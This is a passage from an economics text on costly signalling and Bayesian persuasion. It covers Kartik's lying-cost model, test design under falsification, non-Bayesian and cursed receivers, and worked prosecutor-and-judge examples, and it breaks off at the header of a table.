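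$$-(a-t)^2\ \text{ for the receiver},\qquad -(a-t-b)^2-k(m-t)^2\ \text{ for the sender}.$$

The receiver wants an action that matches the type, while the sender wants one that is higher by the bias $b$. The factor $k$ sets how much the sender loses by lying. This loss may come from the risk that an auditor finds out, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

Suppose low types reveal themselves by making different claims. The receiver can then work out the type from the claim. If a sender of type $t$ claims slightly more, the receiver mistakes it for a slightly higher type, which is worth $2b$ per unit of type. The lie also gets bigger, which costs $2k(m-t)$ per unit of claim. These must balance, so claims rise with type at the rate

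$$m'(t)=\frac{b}{k\,(m(t)-t)}.$$

If type 0 claims to be 0, the solution is

$$e^{-km/b}=1-\frac{k}{b}(m-t).$$

For $b=1$ and $k=2$, the equilibrium is roughly as follows.

| Sender's type | Claim | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.35 | 1 | 0.68 |

Almost every type of sender exaggerates. Types below 0.35 reveal themselves completely, but they can't do it by telling the truth. If type 0.2 claimed to be 0.2, the receiver would take it for a type of about 0.04 exaggerating as usual. The sender bears the cost of misreporting even though the receiver isn't deceived, much as workers bear the cost of education in job-market signalling.

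High types can't all reveal themselves because no claim can exceed 1. By the formula, type 0.57 would already claim 1, which leaves no distinct claims for the types above it. Pooling starts lower, at about 0.35, because types between 0.35 and 0.57 would rather claim 1 and be taken for an average member of the pool. Kartik proves that some pooling remains however large the lying cost parameter $k$ is, although the pool shrinks as $k$ rises. With $b=1$, if $k$ is 0.75 or less, everyone claims to be 1 and the receiver learns nothing.

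These results apply to equilibria in which low types separate at the lowest possible misreporting cost and all high types make the highest claim. Kartik shows that other equilibria fail a refinement that tests whether the receiver's beliefs after unexpected messages are reasonable.

Kartik's model has infinitely many messages for each claim, which are different ways of saying the same thing and carry the same misreporting cost for a given type. A large enough finite number would do, and when the sender always wants to seem as high a type as possible, as with $b=1$, one message per claim is enough. If the highest claim came in two wordings that led to different actions, everyone in the top group would choose the wording that led to the higher action.

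When the bias is small, a second wording of the same claim can be essential. Suppose $b=0.1$ and $k=0.005$. In one equilibrium every type claims to be 1, but types below 0.3 word the claim one way and types above 0.3 another. The receiver chooses 0.15 after the first wording and 0.65 after the second. Type 0.3 is indifferent because its preferred action, 0.4, is halfway between them. Lower types prefer the first wording and higher types the second. Since every type makes the same claim, the receiver learns only from the wording, which doesn't affect the misreporting cost, as in cheap talk.

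If there were only one way of claiming to be 1, the receiver couldn't tell apart the types that made that claim. If all types made it, the receiver would choose 0.5, and type 0, which wants 0.1, would rather admit to being 0. With this bias, an equilibrium of Kartik's form with a single wording for the claim exists only if $k$ is at least about 0.22. So one message per type can be too few when the cost of lying is positive but small.

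Letting the sender stay silent at no cost doesn't change the outcome if the sender always wants to seem as high a type as possible. Kartik shows that the same equilibrium remains if the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest type, because telling the truth then costs no more than silence and leads to an action at least as good for the sender.

### A public test with a private result

Some senders can commit to how they will gather information but not to how they will report it. Nguyen and Tan study when such a sender reveals everything it has learned.

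One set of sufficient conditions has a short proof. Suppose that designing a signal costs nothing, that the sender cares about the receiver's action but not about the state, that the cost of a message depends only on the name of the result, and that the sender always sends the same message after a given result. If two results lead to the same message, the sender can redesign the signal to replace both with the one that gives that message the lower cost. The message then carries the same information about the state as before, so the receiver takes the same action. The sender still prefers that message after the remaining result because the alternatives and their costs have not changed. The sender is at least as well off, and the message now reveals the result exactly, though the result itself may be imprecise about the state.

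Suppose the prosecutor from the section on persuasion can design an investigation whose result is a strength of 1, 2 or 3. Only the prosecutor sees the result. Overstating it by one step costs 0.4, and by two steps 1.5, while a conviction is worth 1. The best investigation is the same as in that section, with 3 as the incriminating result and 1 as the other. Reporting a 1 as a 3 costs more than a conviction is worth, so the prosecutor reports honestly and gets 60 convictions in 100 cases, as with full commitment.

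Now suppose that no investigation can produce a result above 2, although the prosecutor can still claim a 3. If the judge always convicted after a reported 2, the prosecutor would report every 1 as a 2. The prosecutor can instead report each 2 as a 3, and the judge can convict only after a 3, knowing that it is really a 2. There are still 60 convictions, but each carries a misreporting cost of 0.4, so making the reports credible reduces the prosecutor's net payoff by 24, to 36.

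In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) consider a test designed to serve a receiver who will approve or reject an agent. The agent always wants approval and can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. They find that the best tests set a standard stricter than the receiver's own and rely on some deserving agents falsifying to meet it. These tests also give undeserving agents some chance of approval, to keep them from falsifying too.

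If we lower the cost of a two-step lie to 0.8 in the three-type example, type 1 gains 0.2 by falsifying when only those who appear to be type 3 pass. The test can remove this gain by also passing a fifth of those who appear to be type 1 or type 2. Type 2 still prefers to falsify, at a cost of 0.4, because it then passes for certain.

Two grades are enough in this setting. The receiver doesn't see the falsification, so it can't affect how she responds to a grade. Merging grades that lead to the same decision therefore leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a receiver who may detect falsification. Falsification then makes good grades less convincing, and the designer can use this loss to deter it. They find that the best use of detection requires a richer set of grades.

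Suppose that 30 of every 100 engines are clean, and that a regulator approves an engine if it is at least 50 percent likely to be clean. The manufacturer can make dirty engines look clean at no cost. The regulator can find out how many engines the manufacturer has falsified, but not which ones. If the test only passes or fails engines, the manufacturer falsifies until half of the passing engines are dirty. Even if every clean engine passes, the regulator approves 30 dirty engines along with the 30 clean ones.

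A test with three grades does better. It gives an A to two thirds of the engines that look clean, and a B to the other third and to one seventh of the engines that look dirty. The rest fail. Without falsification, the grades are distributed as follows.

| Grade | Clean engines | Dirty engines | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | Approve |
| B | 10 | 10 | Approve |
| Fail | 0 | 60 | Reject |

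If the manufacturer falsifies the reports on even a few engines, more than half of the Bs are dirty and the regulator rejects them all. The manufacturer can then get at most 40 approvals, by falsifying reports until half of the As are dirty, and it gets 40 without falsifying any. It therefore has no reason to falsify, and the regulator approves 30 clean engines and only 10 dirty ones.

Grades A and B lead to the same decision, so merging them would not change what the regulator does when nobody falsifies. But it would spoil the test by changing how she responds when somebody does. The merged grade would contain 30 clean engines and 10 dirty ones, so the manufacturer could add another 20 dirty ones before she objected.

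### Counting the lie as part of the outcome

A common reply is that the revelation principle never failed and the examples define outcomes too narrowly. Strausz argues this for evidence that some types can't present. In his definition, an outcome includes both what the agent gets and the evidence the agent has to show. The agent first makes a free claim about their type, and the mechanism then specifies both parts of the outcome. In the three-type example, the mechanism would be as follows.

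| Free claim | Costly report required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "I am type 1" | 1 | $x$ |
| "I am type 2" | 3 | $y$ |
| "I am type 3" | 3 | $y$ |

All three types now make honest claims. If type 1 claimed to be type 2, it would then have to report 3, at a cost of 1.5. Simulation works again because the designer copies everything, including the costly report.

The free claim can also convey information that the costly report doesn't. In another of Strausz's examples, the designer wants to give types 2 and 3 different versions of $y$, which they like equally. Both types report 3, so the designer needs a free claim to tell them apart. The two wordings of the highest claim in Kartik's model also distinguish types that make the same claim.

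The reply is correct, but Kephart points out that it doesn't help a designer find the best mechanism. She still has to work out which costly report to require of each type, which is the hard computational problem described above. Under the ordinary revelation principle, she doesn't have to work this out, because she can require every type to report honestly.

The restored principle also needs someone to hear the free claim and say which act should follow. In *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023) identify this person with the mediator in Myerson's theory of hidden actions. They treat presenting evidence as an action rather than a message. If a contract can require the action, the agent in effect chooses from a menu of contracts. Otherwise, the mediator can only recommend the action, and the agent must be willing to obey.

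An example from Strausz shows that this difference can matter. Suppose a school wants each of two students to take the course that the student likes less, and the two have opposite tastes. Each student has a personal certificate and a library card, and the two library cards look the same. If the school can insist on certificates, it can assign each student to the intended course. If students may show either document, the school has to assign anyone who shows a library card to one of the courses, and the student who prefers that course will show the card. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that the problem disappears if every type considers the same outcome the worst, such as a sufficiently large fine, because the designer can impose that outcome on anyone who shows the unwanted document.

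In Kartik's model, no mediator hears the sender's true type in confidence and tells it what to claim, and nobody has promised a particular action in return. The sender chooses the claim, and the receiver responds as she likes. Type 0.2 could add a costless remark that it is really 0.2, but type 0.1 could say the same. Only the exaggerated claim of 0.53 carries a misreporting cost high enough to stop type 0.1 from imitating type 0.2, so the receiver has to see that claim itself.

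Adding a mediator would also change the game. A mediator who hears the type can pass on a less precise message, like the device in the example of the novice and the expert, which left the employer better off than direct communication did. An outcome that is possible with a mediator may therefore be impossible when the sender and receiver communicate directly.

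## Receivers who do not update by Bayes' rule

A sender can safely merge messages that lead a Bayesian receiver to the same action, because the belief after the merged message is an average of the beliefs after the separate ones. But people often depart from Bayes' rule, for example by clinging to a first opinion or ignoring how common something was beforehand. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out for which of these mistakes one message per action is still enough. Their sender commits to a signal, reasons correctly and knows how the receiver errs.

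### Mistakes that start from the correct belief

Many receivers who update incorrectly behave as if they first computed the correct posterior $\mu$ and then distorted it into $D(\mu)$, where $D$ is the *distortion function*. This description requires only that the receiver's belief depend on the prior and $\mu$, and on nothing else about the signal. The receiver need not calculate $\mu$.

A conservative receiver, for instance, moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior:

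$$D(\mu)=w\,\mu_0+(1-w)\,\mu .$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. (A cursed receiver facing a single committed sender has the same distortion function.) Another common model, which the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, raises the prior and the likelihoods in Bayes' rule to powers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After message $m$, the receiver's probability for state $\omega$ is proportional to

$$\pi(m\mid\omega)^{\beta}\,\mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad D(\mu)(\omega)\ \propto\ \mu(\omega)^{\beta}\,\mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha-\beta}.$$

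If $\alpha$ is below 1, the receiver gives too little weight to base rates. The receiver learns too little from the evidence if $\beta$ is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. A receiver who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong prior also has a distortion function.

De Clippel and Zhang give a test for whether an updating rule produces beliefs that depend only on the prior and the Bayesian posterior. To pass, the rule must respond only to the ratios between a message's likelihoods in the different states, and not to the message's name or the other messages that could have arrived. Suppose one laboratory result occurs for 80 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent, and another for 8 percent and 2 percent. Both are four times as likely under guilt, so they must leave the receiver with the same belief.

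### The concave closure with a distorted payoff

The graphical method needs only one change. The receiver acts on the distorted belief, but the states still occur with the correct probabilities, so the sender's payoff at the correct posterior $\mu$ is

$$\hat v_D(\mu)=\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,v\big(\hat a(D(\mu)),\omega\big).$$

The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, and the sender's best payoff from a signal is the value of the concave closure of $\hat v_D$ at the prior.

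Suppose the judge from the prosecutor example is conservative with $w=\tfrac12$. Since 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, her belief reaches the threshold of 0.5 only when the correct posterior is at least 0.7. The closure now rises in a straight line up to 0.7, and the prosecutor wins a conviction with probability $0.3/0.7$, or about 43 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. If $w$ were above $5/7$, even conclusive proof of guilt would leave her belief below the threshold.

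A conservative receiver can also be better for the sender. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, an employee, Abe, designs a study of a new venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. His manager drops the venture if her belief that it is good is below two thirds, gives it to Abe if her belief is between two thirds and 0.8, and gives it to his colleague Bob if it is higher. Abe gains 1 from running a good venture and loses 2 from running a bad one. With a Bayesian manager, Abe loses the venture to Bob if the posterior exceeds 0.8, and his best study gives him an expected payoff of 0.25. If the manager puts a weight of one tenth on the prior, her belief is only 0.8 when the correct posterior is $5/6$. Abe can then find out more about the venture without losing it to Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.3.

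The receiver may gain from a mistake too. In the section on persuasion, customers bought a car if its expected fit was at least 0.7, and the dealer sold to everyone whose fit was above 0.4. Suppose instead that customers put a weight of 0.2 on a pessimistic belief that the fit averages 0.1, and the remaining 0.8 on the correct belief. They now buy only if the correct expected fit is at least 0.85. The dealer's best test drive therefore reveals whether the fit is above 0.7, and customers buy exactly when the car is worth buying.

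De Clippel and Zhang prove that for any two different updating rules with one-to-one distortion functions, the sender does better under the first rule in some persuasion problems and under the second in others. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that no single model of the receiver yields the best strategy in every case.

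### When merging changes the decision

The following example is not from the literature, although de Clippel and Zhang use the same updating rule in one of their examples. Three states are equally likely, and the receiver squares likelihoods, so $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$. The receiver gains 1 by taking action $a_1$ instead of $a_2$ in each of the first two states and loses 3 in the third. The receiver therefore takes $a_1$ if the third state seems at most 25 percent likely. The sender always wants $a_1$.

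| Message | Likelihoods in states 1, 2, 3 | Correct posterior | Receiver's belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | $a_1$ |
| $m_2$ | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | $a_1$ |
| Both merged | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | $a_2$ |

With two messages, the receiver always takes $a_1$. Squaring makes the third state look less likely, because it reduces that state's likelihood from 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves a likelihood of 1 unchanged. When the two messages are merged, the resulting message is equally likely in all three states, so squaring has no effect and the receiver switches to $a_2$.

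A sender with only one label for $a_1$ can still use it always in the first two states and with probability $z$ in the third. The receiver takes $a_1$ if $1+1-3z^2\ge0$, so $z$ can be at most $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. At that maximum, the receiver takes $a_1$ about 94 percent of the time.

The merged belief lies off the line between the two old beliefs. After either of the original messages, the receiver gives the third state a probability of 0.2, so every average of the two old beliefs also gives it 0.2. But the merged belief gives it one third. The distortion turns the straight line between the correct posteriors into a curve that bulges across the boundary between the two actions.

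De Clippel and Zhang's theorem turns this observation into a general condition. One message per action is enough if $D$ maps straight lines to straight lines, in the sense that for any posteriors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 there is a $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 with

$$D\big(\lambda\mu_1+(1-\lambda)\mu_2\big)=\gamma\,D(\mu_1)+(1-\gamma)\,D(\mu_2).$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ may differ, but an action that is best at both distorted beliefs is also best at every weighted average of them, so the receiver follows the merged recommendation.

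With three or more states, the condition is close to necessary. If $D$ moves three posteriors on a line to three beliefs that are not on a line, one can choose actions and payoffs so that a boundary separates the middle belief from the outer two, as in the example. For one-to-one distortion functions, de Clippel and Zhang get an exact answer from the fundamental theorem of projective geometry. Recommendations are enough in every problem if and only if $D$ is a *projective transformation*, which has the form

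$$D(\mu)(\omega)=\frac{\sum_{\omega'}A_{\omega\omega'}\,\mu(\omega')}{\sum_{\omega''}\sum_{\omega'}A_{\omega''\omega'}\,\mu(\omega')}$$

for some fixed numbers $A_{\omega\omega'}$. Each new probability is a weighted sum of the correct ones, divided by whatever makes the total 1.

| Receiver's mistake | Belief in state $\omega$, before rescaling to a total of 1 | Recommendations always enough with three or more states? |
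|---|---|---|
| Stays too close to the prior | $w\mu_0(\omega)+(1-w)\mu(\omega)$ | Yes |
| Starts from a wrong prior $\mu_R$ | $\mu(\omega)\,\mu_R(\omega)/\mu_0(\omega)$ | Yes |
| Misweights only the prior ($\beta=1$) | $\mu(\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha-1}$ | Yes |
| Misweights the evidence ($\beta\ne1$) | $\mu(\omega)^\beta\mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha-\beta}$ | No |

With two states, a belief is a single number, so all beliefs stay on one line after $D$ is applied. Merging messages could fail only if the merged belief fell outside the interval between the old ones, and this can't happen if stronger evidence for a state never lowers the receiver's belief in it. A receiver who squares likelihoods meets this condition, so one message per action is enough for that receiver when there are only two states.

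As many messages as types may not be enough if the judge distrusts very strong evidence of guilt. Suppose she updates correctly unless the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9, in which case she concludes that somebody framed the defendant and becomes sure he is innocent. She then acquits after a message with a correct posterior of 0.2 and after one with a correct posterior of 0.95. If a defence lawyer sent these two messages equally often and merged them into one, the correct posterior would be 0.575 and she would convict.

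### The number of states is still enough

Even when action recommendations are not enough, a sender facing a receiver with a distortion function needs no more messages than states, provided that a best signal exists. The correct posterior still determines the sender's payoff, so de Clippel and Zhang can reuse Kamenica and Gentzkow's geometric proof.

Changing one number in the squared-likelihood example makes all three messages necessary. Suppose $a_1$ is worse by 9 instead of 3 in the third state, so that the receiver takes it only if that state seems at most 10 percent likely. The best signal uses two messages that lead to $a_1$, with likelihoods $(1,0,\tfrac13)$ and $(0,1,\tfrac13)$, and a third message that leads to $a_2$ in the remaining cases. The receiver then takes $a_1$ in 89 percent of cases. With only two messages, the sender can get the receiver to take $a_1$ in at most 82 percent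 of cases, even though there are only two actions.

A best signal exists if the distortion function is continuous. If the function jumps, the sender may only be able to approach the highest payoff, not reach it. Suppose the judge's belief jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 once the correct posterior exceeds 0.5. The prosecutor can then get as close as he likes to 60 convictions per 100 defendants, but never reach 60.

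### Mistakes without a distortion function

Some receivers' beliefs depend on more than the correct posterior. De Clippel and Zhang describe a receiver who learns nothing unless every possible message reveals the state. If a school gives an A only to its best graduates but mixes several levels of ability in the other grades, an employer of this kind ignores even the A. The same A would convince the employer if every other grade also identified a single level of ability. With ten levels of ability, a school that prefers full disclosure to none therefore needs ten grades, even if the employer can only hire or reject.

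*Correlation neglect* gives the sender much more power. A receiver with this bias gets a message made up of several reports and knows how reliable each one is, but treats them as independent when they are not. If a judge reads the same report twice and counts it as two independent reports, she squares its likelihoods, as the receiver did in the example above. A sender can also make reports depend on one another in subtler ways.

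Suppose that the prosecutor commissions 42 reports on each defendant. For a guilty defendant, exactly 21 of them, chosen at random, are incriminating. For an innocent one, the same happens 80 percent of the time, and otherwise none are. Each report taken alone therefore incriminates half of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent. A judge who treats the reports as independent multiplies these chances, and after 21 incriminating reports she considers them

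$$\frac{0.5^{42}}{0.4^{21}\times0.6^{21}}=\left(\frac{0.25}{0.24}\right)^{21}\approx2.36$$

times as likely under guilt. This raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to just over 0.5, so she convicts. The correct figure is about 0.35. The prosecutor gets 86 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 60 from a Bayesian judge. With 678 reports built on the same plan, he could incriminate 95 percent of the innocent and get 96.5.

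If the prosecutor merged all the incriminating combinations into a single message, "convict", the judge would have no separate reports to misread. He would correctly put the probability of guilt at 0.35 and acquit. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin proved that a sender with enough correlated reports can induce almost any beliefs in each state, and so get close to the best conceivable payoff. No fixed number of messages can achieve this in general.

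A receiver who ignores a connection between two facts about the world makes a much milder mistake than one who ignores a connection between reports. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) considers a company that cares only whether a project is profitable and a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. The company knows how likely each is but wrongly treats them as independent. In effect, it starts from a wrong prior, so two recommendations, "continue" and "terminate", are enough. In the paper's example, the company's mistake forces the consultant to make "continue" better evidence of profitability. The consultant's chance of getting the decision she wants falls from 95 to 89 percent, while the company's chance of making the right decision for itself rises from 70 to 76 percent.

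### Receivers who are only roughly rational

A receiver who updates correctly may still choose an action that is not quite the best. The best signals are often vulnerable to this because they leave the receiver indifferent. In the original prosecutor example, the slightest error could lead the indifferent judge to acquit. De Clippel and Zhang suggest planning for the worst belief within some distance of the correct one. If the judge's belief may be off by 0.05, the prosecutor should aim for a posterior of 0.55, which reduces convictions by between five and six per 100 defendants. The concave closure still gives the answer, and two messages are still enough.

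Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, allow the receiver to take any action whose expected payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best one, and assume the receiver picks the one that is worst for the sender. In their example, $\delta = 1$ and the receiver has two actions. Two states each have probability just under one half, and each has its own matching action. A third, very rare state matches neither action. The sender and receiver both get 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

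The receiver is then sure to take the right action only when certain of the state, because any doubt brings the two actions' expected payoffs within 1 of each other. With three messages, the sender can reveal the state and get almost 1. With one message per action, the rare state must share a message with a common state. Even that small doubt makes the message useless, so the sender gets at most about one half. Restricting the sender to recommendations can therefore halve the sender's payoff, though the tolerance in this example is as large as the most the receiver can gain by choosing correctly.

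Yang and Zhang replace recommendations with messages that name both the best action and the full set of actions within the tolerance. Merging two messages with the same best action and set changes neither, because each condition that held after both messages also holds on average. The merger cannot hurt the sender, because the receiver must then choose one action for all the merged cases instead of the worst action for the sender after each message. With $n$ actions, this gives at most $n\,2^{n-1}$ messages, or 4 for two actions and 5,120 for ten. The number of states remains an upper bound too, because the posterior determines the worst action.

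They also give fast algorithms for problems with few states or few actions, and prove that no fast exact algorithm exists for the general problem unless P equals NP. Later work studies other kinds of imprecision. In 2025, Lin and Chen extended the study of approximately best responses to a broader class of principal-agent problems, according to *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026), which itself considers a sender who is unsure what the receiver wants and has no probabilities for the receiver's possible preferences.

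Merging can also fail for a receiver who updates correctly and chooses the best action, if they dislike uncertainty itself. A customer who has to plan the afternoon might join a queue if told the wait is 10 minutes, or if told it is 30, but leave if told only that it is one or the other. In *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2019) study such receivers, whose payoffs are not linear in their beliefs. They find that, under a convexity assumption, if there are two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state, the sender needs only messages that reveal the state or narrow it to two possibilities. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) continues this research.

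### A bias that the sender can reassign

Recommendations can be enough even when the receiver's bias follows no fixed function. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) consider a company whose model predicts the probability of an event, such as a product suiting a customer. Customers believe the prediction as stated. The company may distort its predictions, but the average error must stay within a set limit.

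Feng and Tang show that this is equivalent to a persuasion problem in which the sender chooses both a signal and a bias $b(m)$ for each message. If $P(m)$ is the probability of message $m$, and $q(m)$ the correct chance of the event after it, the receiver believes

$$p(m)=q(m)+\frac{b(m)}{P(m)} .$$

The sender can merge two messages that lead to the same action by adding their biases. The new belief is the average of the two old beliefs, weighted by how often each message occurred, so the same action is still best. The average error doesn't rise, and it falls if the old errors went in opposite directions. Suppose customers buy when the predicted rate is 50 percent or more. A company predicts 50 percent for a group whose true rate is 45 percent, and 60 percent for an equally large group whose true rate is 65 percent. If it instead predicts 55 percent for everyone, all of them still buy, and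 the prediction matches the true rate of the combined group.

When the receiver squared likelihoods, merging the messages changed the receiver's error in a way the sender could not control. In this case, the sender sets the bias of the merged message and can choose the bias that keeps the receiver's belief on the line between the beliefs the separate messages produced.

### Saying it more than once

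A sender gains nothing by sending a Bayesian receiver several messages in sequence, since a single message can carry the same information. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the sender often does gain from a sequence when the receiver makes mistakes in updating. They assume that the receiver distorts each update and uses the resulting belief as the prior for the next one.

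The conservative judge moves only halfway to the correct posterior. Under the prosecutor's best single investigation, 57 of every 100 defendants get a result that proves them innocent, but she still gives them a 15 percent chance of being guilty. The prosecutor can exploit this by ordering a second test for them, one that would incriminate every guilty defendant and 3.1 percent of innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, an incriminating result should raise her probability of guilt from 15 to 85 percent. She moves halfway, to 50 percent, and convicts. The prosecutor gets nearly two more convictions per 100 defendants, all of people he knows to be innocent.

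More rounds bring more convictions, but only up to a limit. Azrieli and Das point out that when the defendant is innocent, this judge's belief in guilt can't rise on average, however many rounds there are. The average therefore stays at or below 0.3, so her belief can reach the 0.5 needed to convict for at most 60 percent of innocent defendants. Even if she convicts all the guilty, she convicts at most 72 percent of all defendants.

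Selective repetition also helps a sender who wants the receiver's belief that the state is good to be as high as possible. Suppose that the two states are equally likely and the receiver again moves halfway to the Bayesian posterior. A single message leaves the average belief at 0.5, whatever it reveals. If the sender reveals the state and then repeats the news only when it is good, the belief ends at 0.25 in the bad state and 0.875 in the good one, an average of 0.5625.

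The concave closure no longer gives the best payoff because the correct posterior no longer determines what this receiver believes. The order of the evidence also matters. If a test with 75 percent accuracy points first to the good state and then to the bad one, the receiver ends with a belief of 0.491, while the opposite order leads to 0.509. The correct posterior is 0.5 in both cases.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that, under some regularity conditions, timing never matters if and only if the receiver's distortion rule is *divisible*. A divisible rule leads to the same belief whether the receiver processes several pieces of evidence together or one at a time. Base-rate neglect is not divisible. For example, a judge might take the square root of the prior odds whenever she updates ($\alpha=\tfrac12$, $\beta=1$). With a single investigation, the prosecutor can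 get 76 convictions per 100 defendants. If the prosecutor first submits an uninformative report, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the prosecutor can then get 87 convictions.

Divisibility and the straight-line condition are separate requirements. The receiver who squares likelihoods satisfies only divisibility, so a sender gains nothing from a sequence of messages but may need several messages for the same action. The conservative receiver satisfies only the straight-line condition, so one message per action is enough in a single round, but the sender may do better with several rounds.

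## The cursed receiver

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to its owner. The price is fixed at $1,000. The owner knows which it is, and the owner and buyer decide simultaneously whether to trade. Only the owner of a lemon will agree, so a buyer who thinks this through refuses. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, use this example to describe a buyer who knows that half of all owners are willing to sell but doesn't fully connect an owner's willingness with the quality of the car.

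They measure the mistake by a number χ between 0 and 1, called *cursedness*. A cursed player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but puts weight χ on the belief that all types behave in the same average way and weight $1-\chi$ on how each type really behaves. In a *cursed equilibrium*, everyone does what is best given these beliefs. This is ordinary Bayesian equilibrium when χ is 0, and when χ is 1 players learn nothing about one another's types from what they do. A buyer with cursedness χ thinks that a car whose owner agrees to sell is good with probability $\chi/2$, and so values it at $1{,}500\chi$ dollars. If χ is above two thirds, the buyer agrees to trade and always gets a lemon.

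### From the definition to a belief

Now take one sender and one receiver who sees a single message. The sender's rule gives message $m$ with probability $\pi(m\mid\omega)$ in state $\omega$, and $P(m)$ is the overall probability of the message. A cursed receiver acts as if the rule were

$$\pi^\chi(m\mid\omega)=\chi\,P(m)+(1-\chi)\,\pi(m\mid\omega).$$

The message has the same overall probability under this imagined rule as under the real one, so Bayes' rule gives

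$$\mu^\chi(\omega\mid m)=\frac{\mu_0(\omega)\,\big[\chi P(m)+(1-\chi)\pi(m\mid\omega)\big]}{P(m)}=\chi\,\mu_0(\omega)+(1-\chi)\,\mu(\omega\mid m).$$

The receiver's belief is $\chi$ times the prior plus $1-\chi$ times the correct posterior. Eyster and Rabin prove a version for any number of players, and Lin and Tan (2025) write out the case of one sender and one receiver in *Cursed Job Market Signaling*.

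The conservative receiver of the previous section has the same formula, with $w$ in place of χ, but learns too little from any evidence, including a thermometer reading. The cursed receiver misjudges only how other people's behaviour depends on what they know.

This makes it less obvious that the theory applies to a committed sender. If a laboratory result goes straight to the judge, Eyster and Rabin's framework treats it as the judge's own private information, from which the judge draws correct conclusions. If an official instead learns whether the defendant is guilty and sends whichever message the announced rule requires, the message is another player's action, and the judge underestimates how much it depends on guilt. The probabilities are the same in both cases. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that their predictions can depend on seemingly artificial choices about how to write a game down.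 The calculations below treat the message as the action of a sender who knows the state and must follow the announced rule.

### Kamenica and Gentzkow's proposition, part by part

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 1, a sender can get the same payoffs from signals, from straightforward signals and from Bayes-plausible distributions of posteriors.

With a cursed receiver, straightforward signals are still enough. The cursed belief puts a fixed weight χ on the prior and the rest on the correct posterior, so de Clippel and Zhang's theorem about straight lines applies. Suppose the prior is 0.3, χ is 0.2, and two equally frequent messages have correct posteriors of 0.9 and 0.6. The judge's beliefs are then 0.78 and 0.54. Merging the messages gives a correct posterior of 0.75 and a cursed belief of 0.66, halfway between her two earlier beliefs, so if she convicted after both messages, she still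 convicts after the merged one.

The third part needs a correction if "posteriors" means what the receiver believes. Those beliefs still average to the prior, since they are mixtures of the prior and posteriors that average to the prior. But the sender can no longer produce every set of beliefs with the right average. A cursed receiver never gives a state less than χ times its prior probability. For χ below 1, the sender can produce a distribution of beliefs $\mu'$ exactly when they average to the prior and satisfy

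$$\mu'(\omega)\ \ge\ \chi\,\mu_0(\omega)\quad\text{for every state } \omega .$$

To see that this is enough, let $\mu=(\mu'-\chi\mu_0)/(1-\chi)$ for each $\mu'$. The condition ensures that these are valid probabilities. They average to the prior, so some signal has them as its correct posteriors, and the receiver believes $\mu'$ when the correct posterior is $\mu$. De Clippel and Zhang state the same requirement for any distortion the sender can invert.

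A judge with a prior of 0.3 and χ of one half can only hold beliefs in guilt from 0.15 to 0.65. In the original example, the prosecutor leaves the judge with a belief of either 0 or 0.5. No signal can produce that pair when χ is above zero, because a cursed judge is never certain of innocence.

If "posteriors" means the correct ones, all three parts hold without change. Eyster and Rabin's way of rearranging a cursed player's expected payoff explains why. A cursed receiver makes the same choices as a Bayesian one whose payoffs are

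$$u^\chi(a,\omega)=(1-\chi)\,u(a,\omega)+\chi\sum_{\omega'}\mu_0(\omega')\,u(a,\omega').$$

The altered payoffs below are for the judge with χ of one half, who gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one.

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Acquit | 0.35 | 0.85 |

A Bayesian judge with these payoffs gains 0.3 by convicting someone guilty and loses 0.7 by convicting someone innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.7. The prosecutor therefore faces an ordinary persuasion problem with a stricter judge.

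### The prosecutor and the cursed judge

For any χ below 1, the judge convicts if $0.3\chi+(1-\chi)\mu\ge0.5$, where $\mu$ is the correct posterior. The posterior therefore has to reach

$$\mu^*=\frac{0.5-0.3\,\chi}{1-\chi}.$$

If $\mu^*$ is at most 1, the prosecutor's best investigation leads to a conviction with probability $0.3/\mu^*$, by the same argument as for the conservative judge.

| Cursedness χ | Posterior needed | Probability of conviction | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants | Just verdicts, per 100 defendants |
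|---|---|---|---|---|
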